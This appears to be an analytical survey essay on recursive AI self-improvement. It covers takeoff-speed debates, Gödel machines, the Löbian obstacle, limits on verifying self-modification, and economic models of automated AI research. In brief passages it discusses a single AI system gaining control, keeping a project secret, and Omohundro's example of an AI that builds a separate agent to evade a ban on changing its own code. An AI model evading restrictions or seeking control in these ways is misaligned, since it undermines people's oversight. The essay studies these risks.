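If people supply the same effort throughout, an eightfold rise in capability takes 21 months if improvement gets easier and more than 26 years if it gets harder. Handing the work to the system helps exactly as much as moving down one row of the table. If the system does the work and improvement gets easier (bottom right), capability becomes infinite after ten months. If the system does the work and improvement gets harder (top right), capability rises by a steady 10 points a month, even though each point takes more work than the last.

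Bostrom's illustration of an explosion resembles the bottom right corner of the table. In his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 and becomes infinite at 18. He bases his assumption that improvement gets easier partly on Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer chips doubled about every two years. If roughly constant effort had produced those doublings, improvement would have become easier as the machines got better, but Thorstad cites an estimate that the research needed for each doubling rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Doubling the hardware also does not mean doubling the intelligence. Both corrections move the estimate up the table, towards slower growth.

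Bostrom also gives more specific reasons to expect low difficulty. Hardware may improve, a system could absorb a library the size of the Library of Congress, or developers might be a single software insight away from superintelligence. Thorstad accepts that hardware and reading would help, but sees no reason to think they would help enough, since humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it. That comparison is weak because no person has read the whole library. Thorstad has a better reply to the suggestion about software, accepting that such an insight is possible but objecting that Bostrom offers no evidence that one exists.

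### One system or many

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether the gains could stay within one system. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that develops a set of tools, uses each to improve the others and sells almost nothing until it can dominate most industries. He thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. The team did not come to dominate any industry, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large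 community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's project had too little recursion. Through most of history, he argued, the process that makes improvements has been separate from the thing it improves. Evolution can produce a better amoeba without becoming better at evolution. Exceptions such as sex and science changed the improving process itself, and he thought progress sped up after them. An AI that could redesign itself completely would be both the process making the improvements and the thing being improved.

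He illustrated the difference in *Sustained Strong Recursion* with a man who buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the $500. After 50 years the man has collected $25,000 and still has the original $10,000. If he had reinvested every payment at the same rate, he would have about $115,000.

Hanson tested this theory against history. If changes to the improving process matter most, they should coincide with the largest jumps in growth. He found that the arrival of humans, farming and industry had raised growth rates by similar amounts, and he doubted that writing caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote hardly helped farmers. Yudkowsky replied that growth is the wrong measure. A new kind of wolf that hunts 20 percent better but burns 10 percent more energy may replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves. The wolf example is fair, but rejecting growth as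 the measure leaves very little historical evidence that could count against Yudkowsky's theory.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AI systems would trade what they learned. Yudkowsky expected systems with different designs to store knowledge in incompatible forms, so that relearning something would be easier than importing it. Hanson expected standards to converge, as they have in other technologies, and groups that share improvements to beat those that start from scratch on their own. He added that any AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows.

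Language models support Hanson's view on trade between AI projects. They acquire human knowledge through pretraining, and because they read and write ordinary text, one model can learn from another's answers even if their weights have nothing in common. However, a company can still keep a new training method secret, so one project could pull ahead even without incompatible designs.

Hanson thought history gave reason to watch for a transition to a world economy growing a hundred or a thousand times faster. The transition would come sometime in the next century and last several years. But he doubted that one small project would capture that growth.

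### Returns on thinking

In 2013 Yudkowsky restated the dispute as a question about what returns a mind gets from investing in thinking, and whether reinvesting those returns leads to ever smaller gains or ever larger ones. The question appears in *New report*, the announcement of his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Starting from ten improvements, the process stops after about a hundred if every ten make it possible to find nine more, but continues indefinitely if they make it possible to find eleven more.

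His evidence comes from human evolution. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection enlarges them only while the extra tissue improves survival and reproduction enough to outweigh the energy it uses. Our ancestors' brains kept growing, and he infers that the benefit of extra brain tissue was rising, presumably because the wiring had improved. In the 2008 debate he had already argued that evolution, under roughly constant selection pressure, did not need exponentially more time for each step towards humans.

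This is evidence about fitness, not problem-solving. If people mainly competed with one another, being slightly more cunning than a neighbour could have greatly increased a person's fitness without making anyone much better at solving hard problems. The evidence also covers only brains up to human size, so it reveals little about returns beyond that.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano drew a different lesson from human evolution in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. The leap from chimpanzees to humans may reflect a change in what selection rewarded, since evolution was not directed at producing engineers. AI developers, however, aim for useful abilities all along. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will build one slightly worse at it, and people will already be using it to speed up research. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff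 Speeds* treats the 2008 debate as the prelude to this disagreement. In its account, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which mechanical gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway.

The disagreement is about whether a nearly complete AI is nearly as good as a complete one. Yudkowsky suspected that general AI mostly fails to work until all its parts are in place, and then improves suddenly. Language models have so far fit Christiano's view better, since each generation was useful before a better one replaced it. Adding a missing part later could still produce a jump.

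### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad grants that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He rejects the claim that there will be a long period of accelerating growth that ends with machines many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

He first argues that growth of this kind is so unusual that claiming it will happen requires exceptional evidence. A quantity that doubles every two years still takes about 20 years to grow a thousandfold, and fast growth often levels off. A well-known 1960 model extended the trend in world population, which would have reached infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect the population to flatten out at around 11 billion by 2100.

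Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a fast rise is not such a special claim. A processor that performs two billion steps a second completes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century. If we have no idea how many steps an intelligence explosion needs, he said, the number will probably fall outside that fairly narrow range, so the process would take less than a week or more than a century. He called this version of the argument naive, and it is, because it ignores experiments and factories that don't run at a processor's speed. Thorstad has the better case here, though he only sets a standard of evidence and doesn't show that nobody can meet it.

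Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. He accepts that AI researchers would cope better with the growing amount of knowledge a researcher has to master, but argues that the remaining ideas would be hard for them to find too. This is a convincing argument that research gets harder, but Bostrom's ratio also includes research effort. If a system's effort grows faster than the difficulty, progress still accelerates. Economists have tried to estimate which grows faster.

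A third obstacle is bottlenecks, since one slow step can hold up a whole process. Thorstad's example, borrowed from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, is another case of Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up but doesn't prevent it from speeding up. The limit could be high. If AI research ran ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take one year.

The fourth argument concerns physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat, and new factories cost billions. Chalmers accepts that physical limits must eventually end any explosion, but doubts that human brains are anywhere near them. Sotala's figures support him. Simulating a brain might take 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations a second, while one theoretical limit for a kilogram of ordinary matter is 10⁴⁰. But part of Thorstad's point is that finding a way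 past each practical limit may take years.

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

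Whether growth is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess ratings, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead means about a hundred to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had noticed that almost any argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence and fails on another, such as a logarithmic one. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure that shows consistent exponential growth. Anthropic's test of speeding up training code is one candidate, but it covers only one task.

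### What counts as fast

Part of the dispute comes from the word "fast", which these writers apply to different events.

| Writer | Event | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | AI rises to superintelligence | Minutes to days is "fast", months to years "moderate" |
| Yudkowsky | One AI system improves itself enormously | A week, though two years would also support his argument |
| Chalmers | AI goes from beyond any person to superintelligence | Within decades |
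| Christiano | World output doubles | "Slow" if a four-year doubling finishes before the first one-year doubling begins |

The takeoff that Christiano calls "slow" would be faster than any economic growth in history, and Chalmers could be right about an intelligence explosion even if it happened at a pace Yudkowsky would consider slow. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, notes that "fast takeoff" usually refers to the shape of the curve, with a growth rate that keeps rising. A takeoff with that shape could still take 30 years.

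How fast the gains seem also depends on the observer. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) compares what people would observe with what the superintelligent minds might experience. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" in which machines design faster processors and then run on them. People would see processor speed double at ever shorter intervals, but to the machines each doubling could seem to take as long as the last.

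Researchers can measure how much more work each new improvement takes than the last, which parts of a research project AI fails to shorten, and how soon competitors match a new method. They can also check whether progress speeds up when AI does more of the research, and AI companies published some early figures on this in 2026. These measurements bear directly on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, Bostrom's ratio and Hanson's claim about sharing. No measurement can settle what counts as "fast" or which scale of intelligence is right.

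The safety risk depends mainly on how long an AI's capabilities take to rise compared with how long others need to react. Thorstad points out that a slower rise would give people more time to respond and rival projects more time to compete, which weakens the argument that one system would end up in control. Sotala thinks that a rise over years or decades could also be dangerous, because a balance between weaker systems might hold only until a breakthrough upset it. Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed a two-year rise. Hanson wrote that if others could see the AI after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

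## What can be proved about programs that rewrite themselves

Disputes about the speed of self-improvement assume that a system can tell whether a change to itself is an improvement. The strictest test is a mathematical proof that the change helps. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that would rewrite itself only after finding such a proof.

### The Gödel machine

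The starting program has two parts. One acts in the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe four things:

- how each instruction changes the state of the hardware
- what the designers assume about the environment
- the text of the starting program, including the proof searcher
- the goal, as a formula for utility, such as expected future reward, which also counts the cost of computation

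A program can hold its own description without an infinite regress, just as a program can print its own text. The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher tries out many small programs that write proofs, giving shorter ones more time.
2. These programs propose rewrites and try to prove that switching to one has a higher utility than leaving the machine as it is.
3. When one of them succeeds, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

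The statement to prove in step 2 is

*u*(switch now) > *u*(keep searching)

where *u* is utility. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem states that if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", in the sense that making it is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find another. The argument is short. The value of searching on already includes every better rewrite that the search might find later, so if waiting were worth more, the inequality would be false.

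This result is weaker than "globally optimal" suggests, because a machine that never finds a proof, and so never changes, still satisfies the theorem. The guarantee also requires the axioms to be true, not just consistent, because consistent axioms can misdescribe the hardware.

Some proofs would be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. The machine may be able to prove that this saves more time than it takes to install, without calculating the utility of installing it or not. But his method of finding proofs can be very slow. It takes at most a constant multiple of the time the best proof-writing program would need, and the constant can be enormous. If that program is 20 instructions long, in a language with ten possible instructions, the multiple is about 10²⁰. At a billion steps a second, a proof that takes 1,000 steps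 to write could take three million years to find.

The optimality theorem holds for any initial searcher, so a modern theorem prover could do this job much faster, but it would still need the axioms. To prove that a new training method will make a language model more useful, the machine would need true statements about people's future requests and about what training does to billions of weights, which nobody has. Schmidhuber addresses uncertainty by adding the axioms of probability theory, but Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the agent must then assume how likely each possible environment is. Because those assumptions are arbitrary, its proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical estimates. Hibbard's objection doesn't apply to claims about code alone, such as that two sorting routines always give the same output. A proof of such a claim covers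 cases that no amount of testing could.

### Trusting a successor

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor with the same axioms and the same rule. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied chains of such agents, each approving the next, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The agent can't check its successor's actions one by one in advance. As Fallenstein and Soares (2015) explain in *Vingean Reflection*, an agent that could predict in detail what a smarter successor would do would already be as smart. It has to reason in general terms:

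1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. If the successor has proved that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 2 requires the agent to trust every proof that its own axioms allow, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to this. Löb's theorem applies to any system that can do basic arithmetic and any statement φ. If the system can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", it can also prove φ.

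To see why, let φ be "pressing the red button is safe", and suppose the system can prove that if φ has a proof, φ is true. Gödel's methods make it possible to write a sentence *L* that means "if *L* has a proof, then φ is true". The system can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose *L* has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that *L* has one. Together with what *L* means, this gives a proof of φ.
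2. If φ has a proof, φ is true, by the assumption of trust.
3. So if *L* has a proof, φ is true. But that is what *L* means, so the system has just proved *L*.
4. *L* therefore has a proof, and φ follows.

The argument holds whatever the button does. An agent that trusted all its own proofs could therefore prove that any action was safe, and its safety rule would no longer prevent anything. A Gödel machine has the same problem whenever the benefit of a rewrite depends on the new program's later proofs being true.

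One way round this "Löbian obstacle" is to give each successor weaker axioms, because a system can often prove that a weaker one is sound. But each generation can then prove less than the one before, and the chain eventually ends. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid this decline. In one, each agent trusts the next provided that the generation's number doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. An agent can check this condition for any particular generation but can't prove it for all of them. A bizarre drawback is that the first agent can prove that the condition fails for some generation, so it concludes that set theory is contradictory.

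The other construction adds an unknown number *k* to the axioms. An agent trusts its successor's proofs as long as *k* is above zero, and each handover lowers *k* by one. Mathematicians outside the system can make *k* as large as they like, but the agent never knows whether *k* is about to reach zero. It is hard to see what such a belief would mean to a real agent.

Other proposals change the logic. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, replaces truth with "assertibility". A system can verify its own soundness in this sense, but it can no longer assume that every statement either is assertible or isn't. He also considers letting the second agent prove theorems but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean barring it from changing some of its code. This is practical, but the machine could no longer rewrite itself completely.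 *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the obstacle in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, including some that underlie game theory, and offers two replacements. Another approach uses probabilities instead of certainties, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes as only a partial workaround.

A program that faces this obstacle can still build a successor, but it can't be certain that the successor's reasoning is sound. People can't prove that their own reasoning is sound either, and engineers replace software every day without such proofs. Certainty matters more as the chain of successors gets longer. If each handover has a 0.1 percent chance of going wrong, a thousand handovers have about a 63 percent chance of at least one failure.

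### No general test for improvement

An AI system could use an automatic verifier, instead of proofs, to accept or reject each rewrite. Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out a perfect verifier. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem applies here because some programs are better than the present version and others are not.

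*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any verifier, one can construct a program it will misjudge. Suppose the current program fails a task, and its proposed replacement runs a copy of the verifier on its own code. The replacement then fails the task if the verifier accepts it and succeeds if the verifier rejects it. So the verifier either accepts a rewrite that doesn't help or rejects one that does.

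Adding randomness to the verifier doesn't solve the problem. If a verifier were wrong at most a third of the time on every candidate, a second program could work through all its possible coin flips, take the majority answer and never be wrong. Keeping the verifier secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists. Moser and colleagues note that their theorems don't cover a verifier that consults a person. This leaves room for human oversight but doesn't show that people judge rewrites well.

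These results apply to verifiers that must handle every possible program. A verifier that requires a proof never accepts a bad rewrite if its axioms are true, but it misses infinitely many good ones. A verifier can avoid both kinds of error on a smaller problem, such as finding which of 50 candidates solves the task within a million steps, because it can run them all. The self-referring candidate then fails because it can't finish running the verifier within the step limit. Schmidhuber had already made a similar response to Rice's theorem, arguing that infinite sets of cases don't matter for a machine with a limited lifetime.

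The smaller question may have a different answer from the one people care about. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which every accepted update makes the system worse. With ten tasks and a time limit on each, it goes like this:

| Version | Correct within the limit (test score) | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
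| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and another one wrong. This happens even though the verifier works as designed and no program is trying to fool it. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, but Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the loss could grow if the system adapted to the test schedule.

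Similar limits apply to safety. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next self-modification. It adds that this doesn't make such systems unsafe. A developer can still prove that a particular rewrite preserves a particular property, or allow only rewrites simple enough to check. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that an agent with limited resources can improve on the tasks it observes, but can't in general certify on its own that it or its successor will do well across tasks it has never seen.

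### When a self-modifying learner still generalises

A learner generalises if it does well on both new examples and those it has already seen. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) asked when a learner that changes itself keeps this ability.

Their answer depends on capacity, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Suppose a learner uses the sign of a polynomial to divide points on a line into two classes. With a polynomial of degree 1, it can match any labels on two points, and with degree 9, any labels on ten. If it then labels ten points perfectly, that is no evidence that it will label an eleventh correctly, because it could have matched random labels equally well. A learner free to raise the degree whenever that improves its score could keep doing so without its predictions getting any better.

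Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if the full set of rules it could reach has finite capacity. The guarantee is that some number of examples, fixed in advance, will with high probability bring the learner close to the best available rule, whatever the source of the data. Limiting the capacity of each version separately isn't enough, because the limits can keep growing as the learner modifies itself. For example, the polynomials up to any given degree have finite capacity, but the set of all polynomials has unlimited capacity.

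The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source, that training and validation data are separate, and that the error on any example is bounded. It treats one kind of self-modification at a time and ignores computing time. Under the same assumptions, a "Two-Gate" rule keeps the learner safe. It accepts a rewrite only if the new rules stay within a family of limited capacity, chosen before anyone looks at the validation data, and if

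new measured error ≤ old measured error − (2ε + τ)

Here ε is the largest likely gap between the measured and true error, and τ is the smallest improvement worth accepting. The factor of two is needed because the two measurements could be wrong in opposite directions. With high probability, every accepted rewrite then lowers the true error by at least τ.

The Two-Gate rule is demanding. Ignoring constants, a capacity of 100 and 10,000 validation examples give an ε of about 0.1, so a rewrite would have to cut the measured error by more than 20 percentage points. The rule also ensures that improvement eventually stops. If the true error starts at 30 percent, the best rule in the family has an error of 10 percent, and τ is one percentage point, the learner can accept at most 20 rewrites. The learner must also be unable to weaken the Two-Gate rule, so either something outside its control has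 to protect the rule or a further rule has to govern changes to it.

The theorem covers every possible source of data, so a learner that breaks its condition may still do well on the data it receives. Large neural networks can often memorise random labels, yet they predict well on real data. The theorem also assumes that the source doesn't change, which is a more serious limitation because an agent that becomes more capable usually gets new tasks.

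*Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test of each rewrite and divides a total allowance for error among the tests. If the allowance is 5 percent, for example, the first test could use 2.5 percent, the second 1.25 percent and so on. The chance of ever accepting a rewrite that doesn't help then stays below 5 percent, provided each test is valid given everything that came before. Later tests require stronger evidence, so the system will miss more real improvements or need more checking.

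### Whether a system would want to improve itself

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to improve themselves unless something counteracts the tendency, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. In a talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2009), he imagined an AI that feels nauseous at the thought of changing its source code. It might treat the nausea as a problem to solve and build a separate agent to do the forbidden computing. His argument is strongest for ambitious, long-term goals, since a system that only has to sort a list in the next minute gains nothing from a month of self-improvement.

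In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2023), the law professor Peter Salib argues that even ambitious AI systems may have reason not to improve themselves, because an improved AI could threaten its original just as a superhuman AI could threaten people. If the successor's goals changed, he points out, it would want to keep the new ones. The original might hope to stop just before its goals shifted, but Salib doubts that it could see the shift coming unless it understood its own workings very well.

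Simple arithmetic shows where Omohundro and Salib differ. Suppose staying the same is worth 1 to the system, a successor with the same goals is worth *b*, a successor with different goals costs it *c*, and the chance of keeping the goals is *q*. Improvement is worthwhile if

*qb* − (1 − *q*)*c* > 1

If *b* is 10 and a failed successor is useless but harmless (*c* = 0), the system should go ahead when *q* is above 10 percent. If a failed successor would work against it (*c* = 20), *q* has to be above 70 percent. Omohundro's conclusion depends on *q* being high or a failed successor doing little harm, and Salib's depends on the opposite.

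The answer also depends on the type of improvement, since running on faster chips needn't change a system's goals, while training a new model from scratch might change them completely. A Gödel machine would address Salib's concern, because it changes its goal only if it can prove that its present goal favours the change. But the Löbian obstacle makes such proofs hard to find for a successor that reasons for itself.

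Salib's argument also requires the AI to notice the danger. On the Lawfare Podcast, he said he expects recursive self-improvement to be less dangerous if the ability to see its risks comes first. A system that could improve itself before it could see those risks would not have this reason to hold back. The AI may also not get to choose. A participant in the online discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving, as an AI?* argues that if models become able to improve themselves, their makers will have them do it. This objection is strong while companies control the training, so an AI's reluctance is a poor safeguard unless the AI is also willing and able to refuse.

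### Improvement by trial

Most self-improving systems today keep changes that do well in tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, uses tests in place of Schmidhuber's proofs. Theorems can still help such systems by limiting the chance that they accept a useless change by luck, and by guaranteeing that new code gives the same output as the old code. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement has been strongest where verification is strongest, and they rank formal proof checkers highest.

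A theorem about test scores can't establish that the test measures what people want. A test score also covers only the present version of a program, while in Schmidhuber's design the value of a rewrite includes its effect on all later rewrites. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that the coding agents with the best scores did not necessarily have the most potential for further self-improvement.

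None of these theorems predicts how fast a system will improve, either. A Gödel machine could find a useful rewrite in its first second or search for a billion years without finding one, and the optimality theorem would hold in both cases.

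## Economic models of AI research that feeds on itself

Economists study the speed of self-improvement by treating better AI methods as the output of an industry whose main input is research. They can then work out what happens once AI starts doing the research. Cunningham and colleagues begin with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones had human researchers in mind, but replacing them with AI turns his model into one of self-improvement.

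### The growth equation

Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *L* the amount of research effort. Efficiency then rises at the speed

d*A*/d*t* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

The exponent λ measures how well researchers work side by side. If λ is 1, twice as many of them make twice as much progress. If it is 0.6, they make only about one and a half times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*:

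growth rate of *A* = *L*^λ / *A*^β

With a fixed staff and a β of 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 41 percent longer than the one before, so a company that wants efficiency to grow at a steady rate has to keep hiring.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains, so research effort rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *L* gives

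growth rate of *A* = *A*^λ / *A*^β = *A*^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if the ratio λ/β, which economists call the return to research, is above 1. The table shows what happens when β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year.

| λ | Return to research (λ/β) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 14 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 10 years |
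| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 7.5 years |
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

Crossing the threshold by a small margin changes little for years. The ratio of λ to β determines whether growth speeds up, but the difference between them determines how sharply. If λ were 0.3 and β 0.25, the return would again be 1.2, but each doubling would take only 3 percent less time than the last, instead of 7 percent.

In the third row, an endless series of doublings would fit into about 15 years, which is impossible in practice. After 60 doublings, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would need about nine million, which a laptop can perform in less than a thousandth of a second. *From AGI to ASI* notes that in finite systems, obstacles usually slow growth long before that point, so the curve ends up S-shaped. The equation is useful for the period in which growth speeds up, but it can't be used to predict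 how long that period lasts.

### Reading the return from history

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but past growth gives their ratio. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, extra effort must have exactly offset the extra difficulty, and so

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Growth rates here are continuously compounded, so a quantity that triples every year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, the return to research is 1.

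Estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold gain a year for pretraining, taken from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They also list later estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole process of building a model. *From AGI to ASI* cites about threefold for image recognition over the past decade and about sixfold for recent models.

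The same survey multiplies three trends to estimate how fast AI's effective computing power has grown. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on chips, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these trends increase effective computing power about elevenfold a year, and better algorithms account for some 45 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, their share would be about 58 percent.

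Research effort is no easier to measure. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, but they include salespeople and lawyers. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of that stock is used for research.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, present estimates of the return for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding successful attempts. The estimates fall on both sides of 1, with much of the probability above it. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is hard to rule out, but that inputs and outputs are both measured too poorly to show that one would happen.

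There is firmer evidence that β is above zero, meaning that research gets harder. Economists have found this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. For AI software, Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies, one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in 2025, which found that past progress doesn't make further progress easy enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. These findings agree with Thorstad's claim that good ideas become harder to find.

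### Several loops at once

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip designs or produces more chips. It puts the chance that each loop alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip design and 80 percent for chip production. These estimates are judgments supported by qualitative argument, and they assume that AI already does the research.

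Loops can also reinforce one another. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.7 percent and chip research by 0.4 percent, while a 1 percent improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.7 percent and software research by 0.4 percent. Neither field could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1 percent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, so together they can sustain acceleration. With more fields, all these effects can be put in a table, and growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of how much it amplifies change overall, is above 1.

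In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a condition of this kind for a whole network of research sectors. They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The result holds even if AI can't yet do some tasks, provided automation spreads to them quickly enough.

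Much depends on that condition. A simulation that begins with software research fully automated assumes the step that critics doubt most, and the date at which its curve becomes infinite is a property of the equations. The more useful finding is that modest automation outside software matters. Even if software research has a return slightly below 1, AI progress could still accelerate, since chips and money could make up the difference.

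The economic loop already operates inside companies, where better models bring in revenue that buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite revenue growth of around threefold a year for AI companies. But investors finance most of the spending, so the loop depends partly on what they expect future models to earn. It is slower than the software loop because it requires building data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

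### Fifteen percent per point

To test whether the software loop is already strong enough, Cunningham and colleagues need a scale for capability. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores so that models from different dates can be compared. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. They express each link in the loop as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

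return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They assume that efficiency and effort each triple every year, which makes the return to research 1. Across past models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 (the number *e*) adds roughly 6.5 points to the ECI score, and they assume that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by the same amount does too. They therefore set the last term at 6.5, counting one ECI point as one unit of logarithmic growth in capability. A different unit would change the second and third terms in opposite directions and leave the product the same.

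They had almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they worked out how large it would have to be for the product to exceed 1. It would have to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

If efficiency triples while training compute stays the same, models gain about seven ECI points. With a return of 1, the next tripling will come just as quickly only if research effort has also tripled. If no extra people or chips are available, the seven-point gain has to produce that whole increase, so each point must raise research effort by about 15 percent, continuously compounded.

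For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and a fourfold uplift at the end, a figure Anthropic's engineers had reported in a survey. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point, which makes the whole product about 0.56. The uplift would have had to be about twelvefold to reach the threshold over the same 16 points.

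### How much the inputs can bear

Other published figures can close the gap between 9 and 15 percent. The next table keeps research effort growing threefold a year and changes only how fast efficiency grows.

| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

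The loop would be almost at the threshold with the sixfold estimate and past it with the tenfold estimate. Effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If total effort were growing fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, the return would be about 0.7 and the threshold about 23 percent. The method also assumes that progress has been steady, which would no longer be true if progress began to accelerate.

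The fourfold uplift is the weakest number. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, and it covers only the work that people do, while research effort also includes experiments that run on chips. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour contributes a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per ECI point.

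However, 9 percent is an average, and the response is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight of the 16 points, the rate over those eight would have been 17 percent, which is above the threshold.

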